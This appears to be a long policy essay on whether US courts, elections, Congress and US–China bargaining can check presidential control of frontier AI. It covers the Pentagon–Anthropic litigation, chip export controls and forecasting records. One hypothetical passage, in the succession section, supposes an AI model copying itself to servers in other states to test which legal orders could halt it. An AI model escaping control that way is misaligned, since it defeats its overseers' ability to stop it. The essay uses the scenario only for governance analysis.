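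*Slaughter* also makes it harder for Congress to design an AI regulator that a president can't control. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed safety board would have the final say on restarting a paused model. She was concerned with how members join such a board, but a president could now probably also fire members who vote against him. Congress could try to model the board on the Federal Reserve, but the Court might not extend the Fed's exception to an AI regulator.

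### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree.

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access to Claude that day. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the two designations in separate courts.

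In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The law he relied on covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do that.

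Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, doubted that officials believed their own explanation. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic lost its separate *Youngstown* argument because it hadn't shown that Trump's directive clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The Pentagon also remains free to choose another vendor. A president who stopped buying from a company without attacking it on social media would therefore be much harder to beat in court.

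In Washington, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The second law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, will "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). He also rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy.

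Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. National Law Review describes a similar danger for ordinary software companies, since a supplier that can push updates can also "manipulate" its product.

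On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

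For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. Overlapping statutes give a president several chances to win.

The dispute offers some support for the view that rival institutions protect one another. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did CCIA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post about the July hearing, mentions language in a defense bill in Congress that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

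### From order to ruling

AI developed quickly while these cases were in court. Anthropic filed its California suit on March 9, and Judge Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. By Anthropic's own measure, published in September, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision.

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The table assumes a doubling time of four months and shows how much task length would grow between a president's action and a court ruling.

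| Case | Action | Ruling | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* | April 1952 | June 1952 | 55 days | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic in California, temporary block | February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | 27 days | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic in California, final ruling | February 27, 2026 | August 27, 2026 | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | March 3, 2026 | September 25, 2026 | Almost 7 months | 3.2 times |
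| *Learning Resources* | April 2025 | February 20, 2026 | Over 10 months | About 6 times |
| *Slaughter* | March 2025 | June 29, 2026 | Over 15 months | About 14 times |

The 1952 row is hypothetical, but it shows that the Supreme Court can settle a major dispute over presidential power in less than two months. Even that would be too slow in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week. At that pace, Judge Lin's temporary block would have come after almost four years' worth of progress.

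Temporary orders often matter more than final rulings because they decide what happens while a case is pending. Judge Lin's order protected most of Anthropic's business within a month. The D.C. Circuit refused to grant a temporary order in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Slaughter won in a lower court in July 2025, but the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. By the time she lost, she had missed most of those 15 months.

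Courts are much less useful when a president does nothing. Rozenshtein notes that under *Heckler v. Chaney*, judges presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If the White House learned about a dangerous model and ignored it, as in the earlier biological weapon example, a judge would have no presidential order to block.

### An agreement without a law

Some of the most important federal AI policy of 2026 gives courts little to review, because it doesn't legally require anything. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable,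 although Trump called it "morally binding."

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026). Without a statute, such a body has only the powers and money that existing agencies can lawfully lend it, and a new president could abolish it on the first day in office.

Under a voluntary agreement, companies could start hiring auditors immediately, without waiting for the FRONTIER Act to pass and its deadlines to arrive. But a company could stop cooperating just as quickly. If it publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception, though the president now controls who sits on the commission.

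Anthropic signed the accord four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. The timing doesn't prove that it signed under pressure, since five other companies signed too and Anthropic has long supported outside testing. But a company that has watched the government exclude a competitor may not feel free to refuse. If a president punished a company for refusing, it could challenge the punishment in court, as Anthropic challenged Hegseth's ban, even though the accord itself couldn't be challenged.

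### How losers can contest a presidential election

Trump can't run again, so voters in 2028 can punish his party, but not him, for his decisions on AI. The election will still decide who holds the president's powers over AI for the following four years, and close elections can take weeks to settle.

Americans vote on November 7, 2028. Each state then counts its ballots and appoints electors, who formally choose the president. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 tightened the rules after Trump's supporters tried to overturn his 2020 defeat:

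- **Certification.** A state's governor, or another official named in its law, must certify its electors by December 13. If the governor certifies the wrong ones, a candidate can sue before a special panel of three federal judges. The Supreme Court can review the panel's decision, and the law calls for a final answer before the electors vote on December 19.
- **The count.** Congress counts the electors' votes on January 6, 2029. The vice president presides but can't reject any votes. An objection needs signatures from a fifth of each chamber, or 87 representatives and 20 senators if every seat is filled. It succeeds only if both chambers vote for it.
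- **No majority.** If no candidate has a majority of electors, the House chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. A candidate needs 26 states.

Under the old rules, one representative and one senator could force a debate on a state's votes. The new rules make a baseless challenge harder, but a close election can still lead to a long dispute. In 2000, the Supreme Court ended the fight over Florida 35 days after the vote.

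A close result can end quietly, as it did in 2026 after a recount in Minnesota's 1st congressional district, where the margin was 317 votes. The House has the final say over disputes about its own seats, and one seat made little difference to the Democrats' majority. A presidential candidate who is 317 votes behind in a decisive state would have far more reason to keep contesting the result.

The transition begins before a disputed election is settled. If more than one candidate still claims victory five days after the election, federal law gives each of them office space and money to prepare, but no authority over AI companies. A new team would depend on the outgoing administration for briefings on secret AI projects, and that administration might have reasons to withhold them.

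### The 2028 calendar

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit when people expect rapid progress. As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

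| Date | Political event | AI forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of Congress | |
| March 2028 | Presidential primaries | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election | |
| December 13, 2028 | Deadline to certify electors | |
| December 19, 2028 | Electors vote | |
| End of 2028 | | Clark's 60% chance of AI building its successor |
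| January 6, 2029 | Congress counts the votes | |
| January 20, 2029 | New term begins at noon | |
| October 2032 | Last weeks of the next presidential campaign | Metaculus estimate for general AI |

If OpenAI meets its target, Trump will be president for the first ten months of automated AI research. That allows two and a half more doublings at the current rate, and there could be many more if the automated researchers speed up progress. The new Congress can investigate and block his nominees throughout that period, but voters can't replace him until it ends.

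The 74 days between the election and the inauguration would matter a lot in a fast takeoff and much less in a slow one. At the current rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about 1.5 times as long over that period. At OpenBrain's pace, there would be more than ten years' worth of algorithmic progress while the outgoing president was still in office.

If the Metaculus estimate is right, the 2028 winner will have almost a full term to prepare for general AI, which will arrive around the time of the 2032 campaign. That would give voters two chances to change AI policy before the most important decisions.

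### Who could give the order?

By law, Trump keeps every presidential power until noon on January 20, 2029, even if he and his party have obviously lost the election. His term then ends automatically, even if the election is still unsettled. If there is no president-elect by then, the vice president-elect acts as president. If there is no vice president-elect either, the Speaker of the House is next in line.

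One person is therefore always legally entitled to the office, but two people could still claim it. Suppose that on January 21 an AI company discovers that its model is copying itself to servers in other states. One claimant orders the company to shut the model down, and the other orders it to keep the model running for a military operation.

- **A pause.** The company can stop its own model without anyone's permission, though it might break a contract by doing so. Reaching the copies is harder, because other data centers may want to see a lawful order first. A state judge could issue one, but it would probably reach only companies within that court's jurisdiction.
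- **A seizure.** Under some older laws, a president can take over plants that refuse orders for military supplies. It's unclear whether a data center counts as a plant. Marshals or soldiers would also have to carry out the seizure, so they would have to decide whose order to obey.
- **A release.** No general federal law lets a president make a company publish its model, and none requires the company to ask him first. A dispute over the presidency would change very little here.

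A disputed succession would therefore weaken the government much more than it would the companies. Executives who wanted to continue could cite whichever claimant agreed with them and wait for a court to decide. In the meantime, as with a deadlocked Congress, whatever was already happening would continue.

### Do they act in time?

Courts can act in time if a president gives a public order that hurts a company willing to sue, and if a judge blocks the order while the case continues. All of this happened in Anthropic's case in California, which worked partly because the company was rich and the order's effects were reversible. Agencies could turn Claude back on, but a judge couldn't recall a model that had already copied itself across the internet, or undo a cyberattack.

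Elections are a less precise restraint than courts, and the next presidential election comes eight months after OpenAI's target date for automating AI research. It will restrain the president mainly if that automation takes longer than the leading companies expect, or if he worries about his party's chances early enough to change course. The midterms have already given his opponents subpoena power and control of the federal budget process, which may restrain him more in 2027 than the distant prospect of a new president.

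A faster remedy would have to be in place before the crisis. Judge Lin could rule within a month because she had a constitutional right and a specific statute to apply. No statute governs when a president may pause, seize or restart a frontier model, so a judge who had to decide that over a weekend would have little to rely on beyond *Youngstown* and the lawyers' arguments.

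## Can a divided United States compete and bargain with China?

A president needs two abilities to deal with China over AI, and a divided country might be good at one and bad at the other. The first is holding a lead, which means keeping American companies ahead and the best chips from China for years at a time. The second is making an agreement that lasts, which takes terms that enough Americans will accept and some reason for Beijing to believe that later presidents will keep them.

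### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people who shaped Biden's policy came to fear that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and saw restricting chips as the way to slow China down.

The Trump administration kept many of these controls, although several of its officials doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and preferred that Chinese AI systems also run on American chips. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Trump announced in August 2025 that the government would take 15% of the revenue from some licensed Nvidia sales to China, and later tied approval of the H200 chip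 to a 25% fee.

Washington's decisions in December 2025 were hard to reconcile. Days after approving the H200 sales, Trump signed a defense law that put limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies into statute, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). An American fund might therefore be unable to invest in a Chinese AI company even if Nvidia could apply to sell it chips. The Senate had also wanted the law to give American customers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove this provision, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

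In January the Commerce Department stopped denying H200 licenses by default and began to review them case by case. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent party in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. The Pentagon now lists all four as companies backed by China's military, though it may not have listed them all when Commerce approved the sales.

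These approvals covered about one and a half times as many AI chips as Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former Republican congressman, puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000. But none of the approved American chips had shipped by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

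### The dispute in November 2026

The cabinet's disagreement became public on November 13. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). He also said Trump had made clear that China should receive nothing above Nvidia's H100, although Trump had approved the more powerful H200 eleven months earlier.

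Three days later, Commerce issued its rule on overseas data centers, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). It also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign manufacturers produce. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers, and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips.

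Many lawmakers wanted to go further, especially after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was necessary agreed to put three bills in the annual defense law, Eastland reports:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** Bars sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. An earlier draft would have made the ban permanent.
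- **Chip Security Act.** Directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act.** Tells American officials to negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then to impose controls on foreign companies.

Congress still has to pass the defense law, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

Allison's three models each explain part of this history.

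| Step | Model that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both administrations withhold the newest chips | Rational actor | Almost any president who wanted to stay ahead of China would do this |
| Trump approves H200 sales | Governmental politics | Nvidia lobbied him for months, while many Republicans in Congress disagreed |
| Commerce approves 879,000 chips | Organizational process | The department applied its own licensing rule, separately from the Pentagon's list |
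| Commerce restricts overseas data centers | Governmental politics | The Treasury and the National Security Council pushed for it |
| Congress moves to restrict chips by law | Governmental politics | Nvidia lost a lobbying fight like the one it had won in 2025 |

The unitary model predicts fairly well that China won't get the newest chips, but not which less advanced ones Washington will let it buy. The H200 decision could have been part of a single plan by Trump to sell China older chips and keep the best ones. But such a plan doesn't explain why Commerce spent months holding up a restriction that four other parts of the executive branch wanted.

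### What the dispute did to the American lead

Both sides of the dispute over chip controls say they want to beat China. A Townhall writer regrets voting for a 1998 law that treated commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip controls to help Huawei in the same way. But in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), the chairmen of two House committees claim that controls have strengthened America's advantage. They spoke after a classified briefing, so outsiders can't check their evidence.

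The satellite comparison is imperfect because Europe could build satellites on its own, whereas most of the world's advanced chips depend on equipment and factories in the United States and a few friendly countries. Huawei's growth doesn't settle the question either, because Beijing had reasons to support a domestic chipmaker even without American controls.

Frequent changes in policy could be worse than either strict controls or open sales. In about a year, US policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China went from presumed denial to case-by-case approval, and then Nvidia stopped shipping it there. A Chinese company planning a data center that will run for five years has good reason to choose Huawei, even in a year when the US government allows Nvidia to sell. American companies would then lose the customer, and China would still build up its own industry. So far, though, the reversals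 have reduced the US lead only slightly, since so few licensed chips reached China.

### Two-level games

An agreement with China would have to survive the same disputes. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with other governments and also with the legislators, interest groups and officials at home whose consent the deal needs. The agreements that the people at home would accept make up a country's *win-set*. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

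Suppose China would let inspectors into its largest data centers if it could buy at least 300,000 restricted chips a year. The president would sell up to 1 million, but the Senate would approve no more than 500,000. The two countries could settle on any number from 300,000 to 500,000, and the Senate's limit would help the president bargain because he could truthfully tell Beijing that he can't go higher. But if the Senate's limit were 200,000, no deal would be possible, even though the president and Beijing both wanted one.

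Division can also help if the other country's demands strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's opening example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Each government was divided over its promise, and the officials who already favored the policy used foreign pressure to win the argument at home.

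The chip bills would change which agreements with China could win approval in the United States. If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law this month, Trump couldn't offer Blackwell-class chips to China until at least June 2028. He has suggested selling them in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The law would make his refusal to sell them more credible, but would also take away something he could trade. The Chip Security Act could make an agreement easier to verify by helping inspectors locate chips.

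### The AI dialogue

Under Biden, the United States and China held the first meeting of an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reported. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to launch another dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

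At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled talks for November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). American officials call the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Bessent said the two countries also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release (UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

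These commitments place little burden on American companies, so few people at home have a reason to block them. But even an incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law. California's reports go to the state, and the White House accord is voluntary. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could cite the channel as a reason to pass the bill, much as officials used foreign pressure in Bonn.

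### A joint slowdown

A slowdown would require much more. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Governments would track chips to verify compliance. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for this did not yet exist.

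Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers would lose revenue, and some lawmakers would expect China to cheat. President Trump also seems opposed. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States rejects "globalist" regulation and wouldn't allow anyone to stifle superintelligence, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

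If a president changed his mind, he would still have no statute that lets him pause all frontier training, and a promise to Xi wouldn't create one. Even a treaty might not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

### Treaties and executive agreements

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In the new Senate, a treaty that Trump supported would need 23 Democratic votes even if every Republican voted for it. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71–26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favor. But in 1999 it rejected a nuclear test ban treaty, 48–51. A treaty limiting AI would probably face more opposition from business than either of those treaties did.

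Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or an even less formal political commitment. Barack Obama used a political commitment for the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could end the deal "with the stroke of a pen." A majority of the Senate opposed the deal that September, but 42 Democrats blocked a vote on a resolution against it.

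Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began exceeding them the following year. If the United States and China paused their largest AI training runs under a similar deal and a new US president withdrew, China might not recover the progress it had given up. China would therefore have good reason to demand early benefits or to keep a secret project as insurance.

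Even a treaty may not last, because a president can usually withdraw from it without another Senate vote. In 1988 the Senate voted 93–5 to approve a treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

Congress could make a slowdown more durable by writing the limits on companies into ordinary law. The limits would then stay in force until Congress repealed them, even if a president left the agreement. By Tsebelis's reasoning, such a law would be hard to pass but also hard to repeal. American division is therefore a bigger obstacle to reaching this kind of agreement than to keeping it. Informal agreements are easier to reach, because a president can make them alone, but harder to keep.

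### Polarization and American credibility

In *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), the political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that polarization makes it harder for presidents to get support from both parties for treaties and other risky commitments, and harder for the parties to agree on the lessons of past failures. He also argued that it makes sharp reversals more likely when the presidency changes hands, so allies and adversaries have less reason to rely on American promises. His case rests mainly on the historical record, where the effects of polarization are hard to separate from those of other causes, such as a new president's personal views.

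In a survey experiment for *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022), Rachel Myrick emphasized to some British adults how polarized the United States was. This made them more negative about the relationship between the two countries, especially about its long-term future and less so about immediate security concerns. The result may not apply to Chinese negotiators, who follow American politics closely and already distrust Washington. But an agreement to slow AI would also depend on long-term expectations.

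Domestic opposition can make a government's threats more credible. In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001), Schultz argued that an opposition party has reason to speak out against a threat that voters won't support. If it backs the government instead, a foreign rival learns that the threat is serious. In his data on international disputes since the nineteenth century, countries were less likely to resist threats from democracies. By this reasoning, Beijing should take chip limits seriously because Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the leaders of the two parties in the House, both support them.

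Trump has made his promises to China sound personal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he told Xi in Shenzhen the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has to leave office in January 2029.

### Is China an exception to polarization?

Perhaps Schultz's argument doesn't apply to China, because both parties are hostile to China. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to require export licenses for advanced chips, even though the White House opposed the bill (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). After Democrats won the House in November, Jeffries promised to work for tighter export limits (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)), although the activist Laura Loomer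 had warned that a Democratic House might let him approve chip sales to China.

But a shared enemy doesn't always bring the parties together. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick analyzed speeches in Congress and opinion polls, and ran an experiment that emphasized the threat from China. She found little evidence that foreign threats reduce polarization. Politicians and voters respond to a threat according to their existing political conflicts.

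The chip votes are still good evidence that the parties agree on this one policy, and they suggest that Washington could keep strict controls for years. But the hostility toward China behind those votes also makes a joint slowdown in AI development harder, because either party could attack the other for trusting China.

### Who benefits from the race

Some critics think American companies exaggerated the race with China to protect themselves from regulation. Transformer traces the companies' warnings about China back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese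 ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead.

The AI Now Institute, which favors stronger regulation of technology companies, finds that the industry also used the race with China to argue against a federal privacy law and antitrust bills. The argument was useful to the industry, but that does not show it was false.

The story of a race with China doesn't help every company. The government uses it to justify export controls, which close off a huge market to Nvidia. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. People who agree that the country must win can support opposite policies, and which policy prevails depends on domestic politics.

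There is also doubt about whether China is racing toward the same goal. Its main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because an American project to gain a decisive advantage could cause China to start one of its own.

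The United States and China are rivals in AI. The House chairmen accuse China of smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and copying American models by training on their outputs. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though Beijing's plans emphasize other uses of AI.

The United States and China can compete over chips and military power without both racing to superintelligence, and how they bargain depends on whether China is in that race. If Beijing mostly wants AI for its factories and services, a limit on the largest training runs would interfere relatively little with its plans, so the main obstacle to a joint slowdown might be in Washington. If Beijing secretly wants to build superintelligence first, American negotiators would need inspections strict enough to catch a hidden project, and both governments would have to persuade their own militaries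 and companies to let the inspectors in.

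## How forecasts can include American politics

Forecasts that treat the United States as one actor predict some of its chip policy but miss the disputes inside the executive branch. So far, forecasters have rarely scored political predictions as carefully as predictions about AI models, but doing so could show them where the single-actor assumption fails.

### AI 2027's political record

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, on measures such as coding ability, revenue and computing power. It didn't grade any predictions about American politics, mainly because the scenario's chapters on 2025 contain almost none. Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* also has none about American politics. Of its five predictions, the only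 political one is that China will nationalize AI research.

Most of the scenario's American political events happen in 2027, so it's too early to score them. But events through December 2026 give some idea of whether the country is heading where Kokotajlo and colleagues expected.

| Prediction | Date in the story | Events through December 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | The period ends on December 31 | Too early |
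| The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the leading company | Late 2026 | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic; its work with other companies is hard to see from outside | Mixed |
| Only the executive branch can stop the leading company | February 2027 | No AI law lets Congress or a state halt a model, but none clearly lets the president do it either | Partly right |
| Trailing companies seek regulation to slow the leader | July 2027 | Anthropic funds a network that wants stricter rules, but it isn't clearly trailing | Partly right |
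| 60% of Americans disapprove of the leading company | July 2027 | About 60% oppose AI data centers nearby | Right direction, different question |
| The White House placates voters with job training and unemployment insurance | August 2027 | Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies | Too early |
| Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% call AI the top problem | October 2027 | Democrats gain subpoena power in January; 1% called AI the biggest issue in June | Too early |

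The prediction about rival companies depends on one company having a clear lead. In February the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at zero to two months, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. When companies are this close, they have less reason to ask for rules that would slow the leader, since any of them could be leading by the time the rules take effect.

The scenario gives Congress a marginal role, which is accurate for lawmaking, since Congress has enacted no rules for frontier developers. But Congress also refused twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws, which left California and New York free to regulate. Forecasters who count only new statutes will miss this kind of influence.

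Errors about the speed of AI can also cause errors about politics. If the story ran at 65% of its original speed from April 2025, when it came out, the events of October 2027 would happen in early 2029. A different president, possibly from the other party, would then be deciding what to do about Agent-4.

In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, which the Biden administration imposed in October 2022. But the executive branch can impose export controls alone, so treating the country as one actor works relatively well when forecasting them.

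### Predictions about Congress and the states

Forecasting platforms have asked more directly about AI law. The final forecast for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates artificial intelligence* gave a 1% chance of a federal law before 2026, and no such law passed. To count, a law had to set binding rules on AI systems or their development. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate AI-generated images of people without their consent, but it was classed as a law about content.

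The proposed ban on state AI laws was harder to predict. The Metaculus question *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025) opened on June 30, 2025, the day before the Senate removed the ban from the budget bill. Forecasters initially gave the ban about a 38% chance, then lowered their estimate to 0.1% within a week.

Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) also resolved to no. Several traders had focused on the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of bills that can pass without 60 Senate votes. Cruz had already rewritten the ban as a condition on broadband money to satisfy that rule.

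The ban failed because Senator Marsha Blackburn changed her mind. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she had agreed to a compromise partly because she hoped it would help her bill on children's online safety. That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the text might not protect what she wanted it to. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called her office, and she abandoned the deal the following evening. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know about Blackburn's online safety bill and how she would react to a legal analysis.

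Predicting that nothing will happen has worked well for Congress but poorly for the states. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act become law* (2025) set a deadline of February 7, 2026, and Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked several experts what Trump's executive order on state AI laws would do. Scott Singer thought the most likely result was a federal system for reporting AI incidents, and that the rest of the order was unlikely to survive in court. A year later there is no such system, although the FRONTIER Act would create one. Singer gave no deadline, so he could still be right. Colorado weakened its law before any court had ruled, so an order can have an effect even if it would eventually lose in court.

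*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts of whether a project led by the US government will build and acquire a very advanced AI system, which the study calls AIR-10. Forecasters gave this a 28% chance on average, compared with 40% among subject-matter experts. Participants thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form, at 14%, and gave only a 3% chance to the government legally compelling a private company. They were very uncertain, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

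Two forecasting questions about 2026 are due to resolve soon. In May, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026?* stood at 26%. A yes requires a statute or order that imposes a new safety requirement on private companies, so the White House accord shouldn't count. Another Manifold question is whether Congress will preempt state AI laws by January 3, 2027. Even a narrow preemption clause would count, as would a law that penalized states for regulating AI, but Congress had passed neither by early December.

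### Predictions about voters

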